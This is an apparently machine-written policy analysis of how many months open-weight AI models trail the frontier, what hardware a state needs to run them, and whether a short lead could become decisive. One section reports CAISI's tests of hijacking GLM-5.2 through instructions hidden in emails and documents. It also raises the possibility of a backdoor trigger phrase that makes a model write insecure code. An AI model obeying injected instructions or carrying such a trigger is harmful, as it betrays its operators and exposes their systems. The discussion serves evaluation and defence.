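A distilled model with a fifth of R1's active parameters scored only slightly below R1 on MATH, but nearly a third lower on GPQA. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work, which would help to explain why open-weight models look weaker on private tests.

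Distillation also can't replace all of the training. Reasoning models learn largely by attempting tasks and getting a reward when they succeed, so a follower still has to build those tasks and pay for the attempts. A company that has caught up cheaply can still try new ideas of its own, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded from the dispute that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us", according to National Herald, but that would follow only if they did nothing but distil.

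Together, these savings roughly account for the measured lag. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four. Its disadvantage then falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If better algorithms and chips bring a threefold gain each year and the follower also doubles its budget yearly, it reaches the leader's old level in about six months. Without distillation, it would take about 15 months. These inputs are all rough, and four is only one reading of "several". But they suggest that open-weight developers could stay this close without a secret breakthrough, and that distillation could account for more than half of their catch-up.

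### Staff and chips

Researchers take unpublished methods with them when they change employers. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way compute-saving methods spread, because leading developers had stopped describing their work. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4.

Some researchers move from leading developers to followers. Several have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, also used to work at OpenAI. But most incentives favour the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Epoch AI estimates that the American companies pay about double even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go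 to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have measured how staff movement affects the lag, and on balance it may well lengthen it.

A follower also needs chips, whatever it has learned from others. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. Companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres. Anthropic points out that even distillation takes advanced chips when done on a large scale.

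The shortage has limited Chinese developers' individual training runs less than their budgets suggest. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a third of the guess for GPT-5, but the gap is much smaller than ten to one. Chinese developers presumably absorb the rest of the shortage by running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers.

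Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. It expects the gap between American and Chinese developers not to narrow much in the next two or three years, as American companies fill new data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said the gap may actually be widening. The steady lag since 2025 does not contradict this. If a follower's compute stays at a constant fraction of the leader's and the other savings continue at the same rate, the formula above gives a constant wait.

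### Reasons to publish weights

A developer that has caught up can still offer its model only as a service, as most leading American companies do. An excluded state then has nothing new to run on its own machines. The lag in the published figures therefore also depends on whether developers choose to publish their weights. Publishing costs a developer money, because other companies can then sell access to its model.

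Chinese developers have published weights mainly to become known and trusted. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning them users around the world and making them real competitors of the American labs, at the cost of revenue. A foreign bank that would hesitate to send customer data to a server in China can download a model and run it itself. A company with the second-best model also has less to lose by giving it away, since buyers who want the best will pay somebody else anyway.

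The success of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model put pressure on competitors, and several other Chinese companies then published weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive.

The Chinese government has so far approved of publishing weights. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this statement as settled policy. The second of the speech's four points was about risk and keeping AI "controllable", and Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict.

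Meta once made the most detailed American case for publishing weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through the work of outside developers. Meta then built its next generation as closed models, though in April 2026 it was reportedly planning to offer open versions "eventually". Zuckerberg's three arguments were as true as before, so Meta's view of its own interest had probably changed.

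Nvidia's interest in open models may last longer, because it sells the chips that run them and can profit even when the models are free. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Nvidia as working with AI developers to widen access to open models. Amazon can profit in a similar way by selling cloud computing. Mistral has no such business, but its downloadable models probably appeal to European customers who want control over where their data go.

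Some of these motives are likely to last longer than others. A developer that publishes weights to become known has less reason to continue once it is known, particularly if its models become good enough to sell at a high price. A chip company's reason for publishing doesn't weaken in this way. Unfortunately for states that would rely on open weights, the companies with the best open models have mostly been those that publish to become known.

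### Flagship models without weights

Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world, but since mid-2024 the company has kept its best models closed while publishing most of the others. In late 2026 it again unveiled its newest flagship Qwen without weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The number of models Alibaba publishes is therefore a poor guide to what it is willing to share.

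On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. During the delay, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. It published the weights before the end of the month. A two-week delay hardly affects the lag, but it sets a precedent for longer delays with more dangerous models.

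Other developers have published their models but weakened some of their skills first. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from these companies have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. They might satisfy a state that wanted to protect its own networks, but for a state that wanted to attack another's, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be further behind than its 93-day lag on a general index implies.

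Licence limits such as Meta's ban on military use hold back much less, because a government in an emergency would probably ignore them.

### China's draft export rules

Much of Chinese developers' caution comes from their government. In July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Worries about American models such as Mythos were part of the reason.

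A formal proposal followed on 16 October. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and core methods of a large model if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
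- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's leading models, which the draft defines as the top ten in public rankings.

No released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October. Four had met the second, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The third could cover almost anything, because a top-ten place for usage, safety or training efficiency would satisfy it, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

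The rules are milder for open releases. In an explanation reprinted by the Chinese financial site 金融界 as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises automatic licences to companies that publish their technology, more or less as soon as they file the form. Technology that is already public would fall outside the rules, so a state that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it without a Chinese licence.

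A temporary requirement to register exports took effect immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to an account linked to Chinese state television that ChinaTechNews.com cites in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The government clearly wanted people to know that releases were continuing.

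The outright bans include technology for using AI to generate malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or government systems. An automatic licence does not exempt a model from these bans, so developers have good reason to remove offensive cyber skills before they publish.

The rules also favour selling access to a model over publishing its weights. A Chinese company could sell foreigners access to a restricted model through a website or an app without a licence, because the technology would stay in China. Publishing the same model would require at least a registration. The extra work is small, but it gives a developer already considering keeping its flagship closed one more reason to do so. ChinaTalk notes an opposite short-term incentive to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

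Those rules were still unfinished at the start of December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary from 20 November, describes the range of technologies and the activities requiring registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), another law firm's account, still treated the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

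Even in their mild form, the rules would give Beijing advance notice of each important release, which it lacked before. The ministry could also stop approving these releases automatically whenever it wished, probably without a new law.

In July, dozens of startups wrote to the Trump administration arguing against a ban or strict curbs on foreign AI models, according to a Straits Times report on the distillation dispute. They thought such limits were worth considering only for the government's own use. A ban could not affect copies already downloaded abroad, but Chinese developers would lose many of the foreign users they publish weights to attract.

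### The companies at the front

Three Chinese companies are behind the short lags. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns holding the open-weight lead in 2026. Shivam counts Alibaba as a fourth important supplier, but Alibaba does not publish the weights of its best models.

With only three companies, a change of strategy by one would be noticeable. If Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service, for instance, its 64-day lag at release would not have applied to the models an excluded state could download. The other two companies would probably have closed some of the gap eventually, since each has held the open-weight lead before.

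The three are also less independent than three companies in different countries would be. They all need chips that the United States tries to keep from them, and the American advisory named all of them as distillers of American models. All three must register their releases with the same ministry in Beijing. An excluded state might reasonably expect one of them to keep publishing if the others stopped for commercial reasons, but not if the Chinese government told all three to stop.

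## What a state needs to run an open-weight model

A state that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips and engineers to run it. The best open-weight models are now so large that many states could run them for only a few users at a time.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. That comes to about 1.4 terabytes (TB), and some parts stored at higher precision bring the file to 1.56 TB. An ordinary hard disk can hold the file, but the chips that run the model need nearly all of it in their own fast memory. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters to generate each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the rest have to be ready too.

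Running Kimi K3 takes at least eight of Nvidia's B300 or GB300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, free software for running language models. Each chip has 288 GB of memory, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face notes, so eight have about 2.3 TB. After the weights are loaded, roughly 0.7 TB is left for conversations in progress, which limits how many people can use the model at once. Eight B200s, the previous generation, do not have enough memory for the weights, so K3 needs 16 of them.

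Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's serving configuration lists 64 or more chips. This differs from vLLM's eight chips mostly because of the number of users. The cloud company Runpod recommends a single eight-chip machine for testing and light internal use, but most operators with real traffic will need several machines, according to vLLM. CoreWeave, another cloud company, fits up to nine copies of K3 on a rack of 72 GB300s and spreads its larger deployments over several racks.

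### Serving a ministry and a country

Lambda, which rents out chips, measured K3's speed on 16 B200 chips. It ran 32 requests at once, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The chips generated 298 tokens a second in total, or about 9 per request, so a full answer took nearly four minutes.

Larger installations process many more tokens per chip. vLLM reports over 2,000 tokens per second per chip on GB300 racks set up for high volume. Lambda's rate was 93, counting both the tokens K3 read and those it wrote. If vLLM's figure also counts both, its rate per chip was more than 20 times Lambda's.

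Serving an agent takes more computing power than answering a person's questions, because agents work for long periods and keep rereading what they have done. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* compares chips by replaying coding agents' sessions. B300s, presumably eight in one server, handled about nine agents at once at 57 tokens per second each.

These measurements allow a rough estimate, with the following assumptions:

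- A ministry has 10,000 staff, who each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day. The questions are as long as Lambda's and arrive evenly.
- A country has 10 million workers who do the same.
- Agents run day and night at SemiAnalysis's speed.
- A chip costs about $2.30 an hour, SemiAnalysis's July 2026 estimate for a large cloud company that owns its B300s or GB300s.

The ministry's staff would need about 7,100 tokens of output per second. That takes 384 chips at Lambda's rate. At vLLM's rate it takes only 18, or 24 in practice, because K3 needs chips in groups of eight.

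| Use | Chips | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 10,000 staff asking questions | 24–384 | $0.5–7.6 million |
| Ministry, 500 agents | 320–450 | $6.5–9 million |
| Country, 10 million workers asking questions | 18,000–380,000 | $0.4–7.5 billion |
| Country, 1 million agents | 640,000–890,000 | $13–18 billion |

A ministry would pay more per chip than a large cloud company, perhaps twice as much, and would need spare capacity for busy hours. Even so, almost any government could afford to run a model that answers its own staff's questions. But running a million agents would take 1.3 to 1.8 gigawatts if each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling. That is about the output of one or two large nuclear reactors, and few countries could set aside that much power for AI, even if they could buy the chips.

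Running agents costs about $10 per million tokens written, because nine agents write about 1.8 million tokens an hour on a server that costs $18 an hour. SemiAnalysis gives a much lower figure of $0.11 per million tokens on B300s, but nearly all of those tokens must be text that the agents reread.

### The usable lag

A state that cannot run K3 can choose a smaller model, but it will be further behind the frontier. Mozilla's analysis of data to 1 September 2026 found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs these models) scored 40. Tom's Hardware notes that these scores are 10 and 23 points below the top, a bigger drop than the usual four-month lag suggests. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months compares models that customers use through a service, so it is of little use for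 estimating the lag for a state with one server.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores on nearly the same version of the index, which help convert these points into months. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 55, so closed models had passed the one-server score of 52.6 by then, at least four months before Mozilla's cut-off. If GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed it in March, the lag was six months.

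The single-GPU score is a little below Kimi K2.6's 43 points. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, closed models passed K2.6 in November 2025, more than nine months before Mozilla's cut-off. GPT-5, which scored slightly below K2.6 on that index, came out in August 2025, so the single-GPU lag may have been as long as 13 months. K3 scored above every closed model on the June list except Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released early that month.

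| Computing capacity | Best model the state can run | Usable lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large: hundreds of recent chips or more | Kimi K3 | About 3 months |
| Modest: a few servers | Best on one server | 4–6 months |
| Almost none: a few GPUs | Best on one GPU | 9–13 months |

The dates for the bottom row come from two different indexes and could easily be wrong by a few months. K3 also does better on the Intelligence Index than on some other measures, so all three lags may be underestimates. The bottom row is for only a handful of users, and a state with a few GPUs could not offer even the weaker model to all its civil servants.

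A state can also fall behind without losing any hardware, because newer models may need more chips. The Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer published a guide to running Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model of early 2026, on one server with eight H200 chips (*Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*). NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* calls for 32 H200s, or four such servers, to run K3.

Smaller models may still be good enough for most of what a government does. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. That is only a guess, but a state with one server could sensibly run a smaller model on it for summaries and routine code, and save its money for the few problems that need K3.

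### Does consumer hardware still catch up within a year?

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that were still true, even a very poor state would have a tolerable fallback for small-scale use.

It is now doubtful. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a data-centre chip. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it beat o3-mini, released in January 2025, but not o3 or o4-mini, released that April. The best single-chip model was therefore at least three and a half months behind the closed frontier. The equivalent estimate for September 2026 is 9 to 13 months. Mozilla's single GPU may well be a data-centre chip, with far more memory than a consumer card.

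By late November 2026, small open-weight models were far behind the large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, 47 points on a newer version of the index. Tencent's Hy4, with 774 billion parameters, has 35, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which a good consumer card could hold in compressed form, has 20. This is partly because the best open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory on consumer cards. Epoch AI's finding may still hold for some tasks, but a government should no longer count on it.

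### The same weights, different results

Inference capacity also affects how well a model performs. K3 reasons at length before it answers, and according to vLLM, a low test score is more often due to answers being cut off than to answers being wrong. A state that saves money by tightly limiting reasoning would get worse answers from the same weights. GPT-5.3 Codex's results in the Lyptus Research study similarly depended on its token limit.

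A state with more chips can also run many agents on the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one agent has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in a program. Together, 9 agents would have a 37% chance and 100 agents a 99% chance. A single B300 server can run about nine agents at 57 tokens a second, but only two at 154 tokens a second.

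Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. Extra attempts also help less when nobody can easily tell which answer is right, as with policy advice. They work unusually well for finding software flaws, because an agent can test whether an exploit works. A small state could therefore have the same model as a large one and still be much worse at finding vulnerabilities in its own networks.

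### Chips, engineers and fine-tuning

Export controls on the newest chips make K3 more expensive to run, but not impossible. The cloud company Hyperstack runs it on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Older chips are much less efficient, though. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $4.85 per million tokens on H200s, compared with $0.05 to $0.22 on GB300s. Better software could probably narrow that gap, because the H200 test handled only about one session at a time. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of technical instructions for the model, also covers AMD chips and links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips, which a state might be able to buy if America refused to sell it Nvidia's.

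Running such a model takes skilled engineers. Lambda found that its 16 B200 GPUs froze unless it set certain options, and vLLM warns that one wrong setting on AMD chips can corrupt the model's output without an error message. In a Mozilla survey reported by Business Standard, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed models. Large companies did only slightly better with open models than small ones did, so a big budget may not solve the problem. AI projects built entirely in-house, the route a government would take to be independent of suppliers, had the lowest success rate, at 33%, compared with 67% for projects with help from an established vendor.

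Fine-tuning needs more hardware than running the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so K3 would need 45 TB, the memory of at least 156 B300s. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less hardware and may be enough to teach a model a ministry's procedures. Restoring a skill that the developer left out could be harder. Moonshot released only a restricted version of K3.1 Pro for download. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* reports that Moonshot removed cyber data from this version's training, and that it scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, while an unrestricted version scored 90.5%.

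### Trusting a foreign developer's model

A state that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send its data to China. But it still has to decide whether to trust what the model does with that data, especially if the model works as an agent that can send emails or change files.

CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that it read while working. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used software that kept refining its attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. These results are fairly encouraging, particularly because an American agency has little reason to overstate the security of a Chinese company's model.

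GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse than the American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help build exploits in ten longer tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who hosts the model can also remove its safeguards, so a ministry would need its own controls on what staff can ask for.

None of these tests could rule out a hidden flaw planted by the developer, such as a phrase that makes the model write insecure code. A state can reduce the damage by limiting what the model can reach and having people or other models check its work. It can also repeat some of the developer's published tests, as CAISI did, to check that it has set up the model correctly. Two months of review before each new model goes into use would add two months to the usable lag.

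### Renting instead of owning

A state that rented access to a hosted model would not have to buy chips or hire many specialists, and it could choose among hosts. Artificial Analysis lists 21 companies that offer K3.1 Pro and 30 that offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If one raised its prices or cut the state off, another could run the same weights, which is an advantage over buying access to a closed model. Renting would also let a state with almost no hardware use K3 at the same lag as a rich state.

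This works as long as somebody is willing and allowed to sell. Many hosts are American, and nearly all depend on American chips. The US government showed with its June order against Anthropic's models that it will cut off foreign customers at short notice. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were worried enough about a possible American ban or limit on open models to join a letter to policymakers opposing it, according to the research firm IDC (2026). Moonshot also has some control, because hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with the company, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

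A single project would make renting even riskier. Its government could order hosts to stop serving certain states, or the project could buy so much capacity that little was left for anyone else. Excluded states would then all be looking for chips at once. Renting is a good way to add capacity in normal times, but a state that wants a fallback should own enough chips for the work it cannot stop, even if those chips run a weaker model.

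## How a lag in months becomes a difference in capability

The faster the frontier moves, the more a lag of four months costs.

### The conversion

If a measure of capability doubles every D months, a lag of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

This is the earlier formula for a lag in task length, solved for the ratio instead of the number of months. It assumes steady exponential growth, which METR's time horizon measure has roughly followed since 2019. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

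Estimates of the doubling time have changed. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 3.6 months, which it takes from the news site The Information.

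The table gives the leader's advantage at several rates of progress. Nobody has measured a doubling time of one month, so that column only shows the effect very fast progress would have.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 | 6.7 | 256 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | 28 | 16,384 |

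The three-month row roughly matches Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in early December, and the other rows are the low, middle and high estimates of the total lag. Suppose the best closed model can do 16-hour tasks. A model four months behind can do eight-hour tasks if task length doubles every four months, tasks of about six hours if it doubles every 89 days, and only one-hour tasks if it doubles every month.

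### What a factor of two is worth

The factors are less exact than they look. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. Only 31 of those 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

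The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in them might cut the time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The errors mostly affect models near the limit of the test, so they exaggerate the leader's advantage. If only the leader's time horizon needs a 30% cut, a twofold lead becomes a 1.4-fold lead.

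Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research. But it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it studied, so the ratio between two models' time horizons may be similar in those fields, even though the horizons themselves differ in length.

Even a time horizon exactly twice as long would not make the leader's model twice as powerful. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A state whose model can do only one-hour tasks can run many copies and finish that work about as well as a project whose model can do two-hour tasks. The longer horizon matters when the work can't be divided into shorter tasks, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault.

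A weaker model may also fail completely at some tasks while doing others perfectly. GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that were about as long as its time horizon, and never succeeded at another third. More attempts would not have helped much with the tasks it never solved.

### Abilities that appear within one generation

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network shows how quickly a new ability can appear. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The average rose by less than 40%, but a partial attack is no use to an attacker who needs control of the whole network.

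Open-weight models reached the same point within four months. In June, GLM-5.2 got no further than step 11. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps and finished one attempt in ten. By then, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven attempts in ten.

One success in ten may be enough for some purposes. If the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the first few failures would probably alert the defenders.

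K3 did worse on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. It earned 32% of the available credit, some of which rewards partial progress such as making the program crash. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. A government with almost no ability to carry out such attacks could easily think it had a weak version of that ability if it saw only the 32% score.

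AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on the 32-step network in *The Decoder*'s July account, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A state with a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would have been only a few months behind but would have lacked this ability entirely.

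The test was easier than a real attack on a well-guarded company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI meant to protect. AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI models, so outsiders don't know how an open-weight model would perform.

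With thresholds like these, a state with a four-month lag gets each new ability four months late, whatever the doubling time. Faster progress increases the number of abilities it lacks at once. The state usually lacks one important ability if a new one appears every four months, but eight or nine if one appears every two weeks, and an opponent could combine those.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

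In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the importance of a project's lead in the race to build the first superintelligence depends on how it compares with the duration of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months will hardly matter.

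To judge how long leads usually are, Bostrom listed six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
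| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb fits the Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955, rather than the 1953 test of a cruder design. The one-month gap for human spaceflight counts Alan Shepard's short flight in May 1961, which did not reach orbit. The gap to the first American orbital flight was ten months. For missiles, the Soviet Union was ahead if the gap is measured by first flight instead of deployment. Still, gaps of a few months to a few years seem normal, and the open-weight lag is at the short end of that range.

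A lead can be decisive even if it is shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagined a takeoff of one year, with a second project six months behind the first. Each project's AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point where its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. It takes another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

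Bostrom also gave a simple growth curve. Before the crossover, people double the system's capability every 18 months. Afterwards the system's own contribution grows with its capability, so the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability rises about a thousandfold within 18 months. If a follower goes through the same curve four months later, it has 86% of the leader's capability when the leader reaches the crossover. It has 55% twelve months after the leader's crossover and 18% after seventeen months, although its lag is still four months. Bostrom meant the curve as an illustration, and real growth would slow near physical limits.

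More recent writers apply the same reasoning to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a side with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development, which would lengthen the lead.

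To illustrate such a speed-up, MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. At that speed, a four-month lag contains as much change as 40 months did before, which is not much less than the 49 months when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

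### Why a lead might not be decisive

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed Bostrom's conclusion in a note for KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

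That argument is a good reply to fears of a small company taking over the world, but a weaker one to fears of a national project doing so, because a project with a trillion dollars needs only a tenfold jump to reach the same output.

Progress may also be uneven. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that the leader may hit a bottleneck, which gives its competitors time to catch up. It also argues that a small lead is usually not enough for dominance, since America's early lead in nuclear weapons did not allow it to dominate the Soviet Union. Bostrom, however, thinks America may have had a decisive advantage in those years and not used it. An excluded state can take some comfort from the paper's reading, but it would be rash to rely on a leader not using a decisive advantage.

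Other bottlenecks lie outside software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that AI will soon enable a country to manufacture new weapons fast enough for a decisive advantage, because robotics is progressing comparatively slowly. If a weapons factory takes two years to build, a state four months behind in design can start its own long before the leader's is finished. Slow manufacturing doesn't protect that state from cyberattacks, which don't need a factory.

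Slow adoption could also shrink a lead. Suppose the leading country's armed forces take a year to put a new model to use, and an excluded state's take six months. If the excluded state gets an equivalent model four months late, it will still be using it two months before the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, though it also treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. Today's slow adoption is only a weak guide to how quickly armed forces would adopt later models, because a model that can do a whole job by itself might require much less reorganisation.

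*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing assumes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption makes racing dangerous, partly because it raises the risk of war between great powers. A rival that expected to face such an advantage within months might attack first.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

This depends heavily on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for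 most of the increase.

Doubling the pace halves the doubling time. If the doubling time was four months before, a four-month lag now means a factor of 4 in task length instead of 2. At the ends of METR's range, the factor would be about 2.5 or 8. The conversion is rough because the estimate of a doubled pace uses the ECI rather than task length.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted many of the findings METR considered most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, according to METR's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

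METR's November tests of public models are more mixed. The 3.6-month doubling time is only slightly shorter than four months. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is harder to train for than coding because nobody can check the choices automatically. AI could still double the pace by taking over the coding and experiments while people choose what to study.

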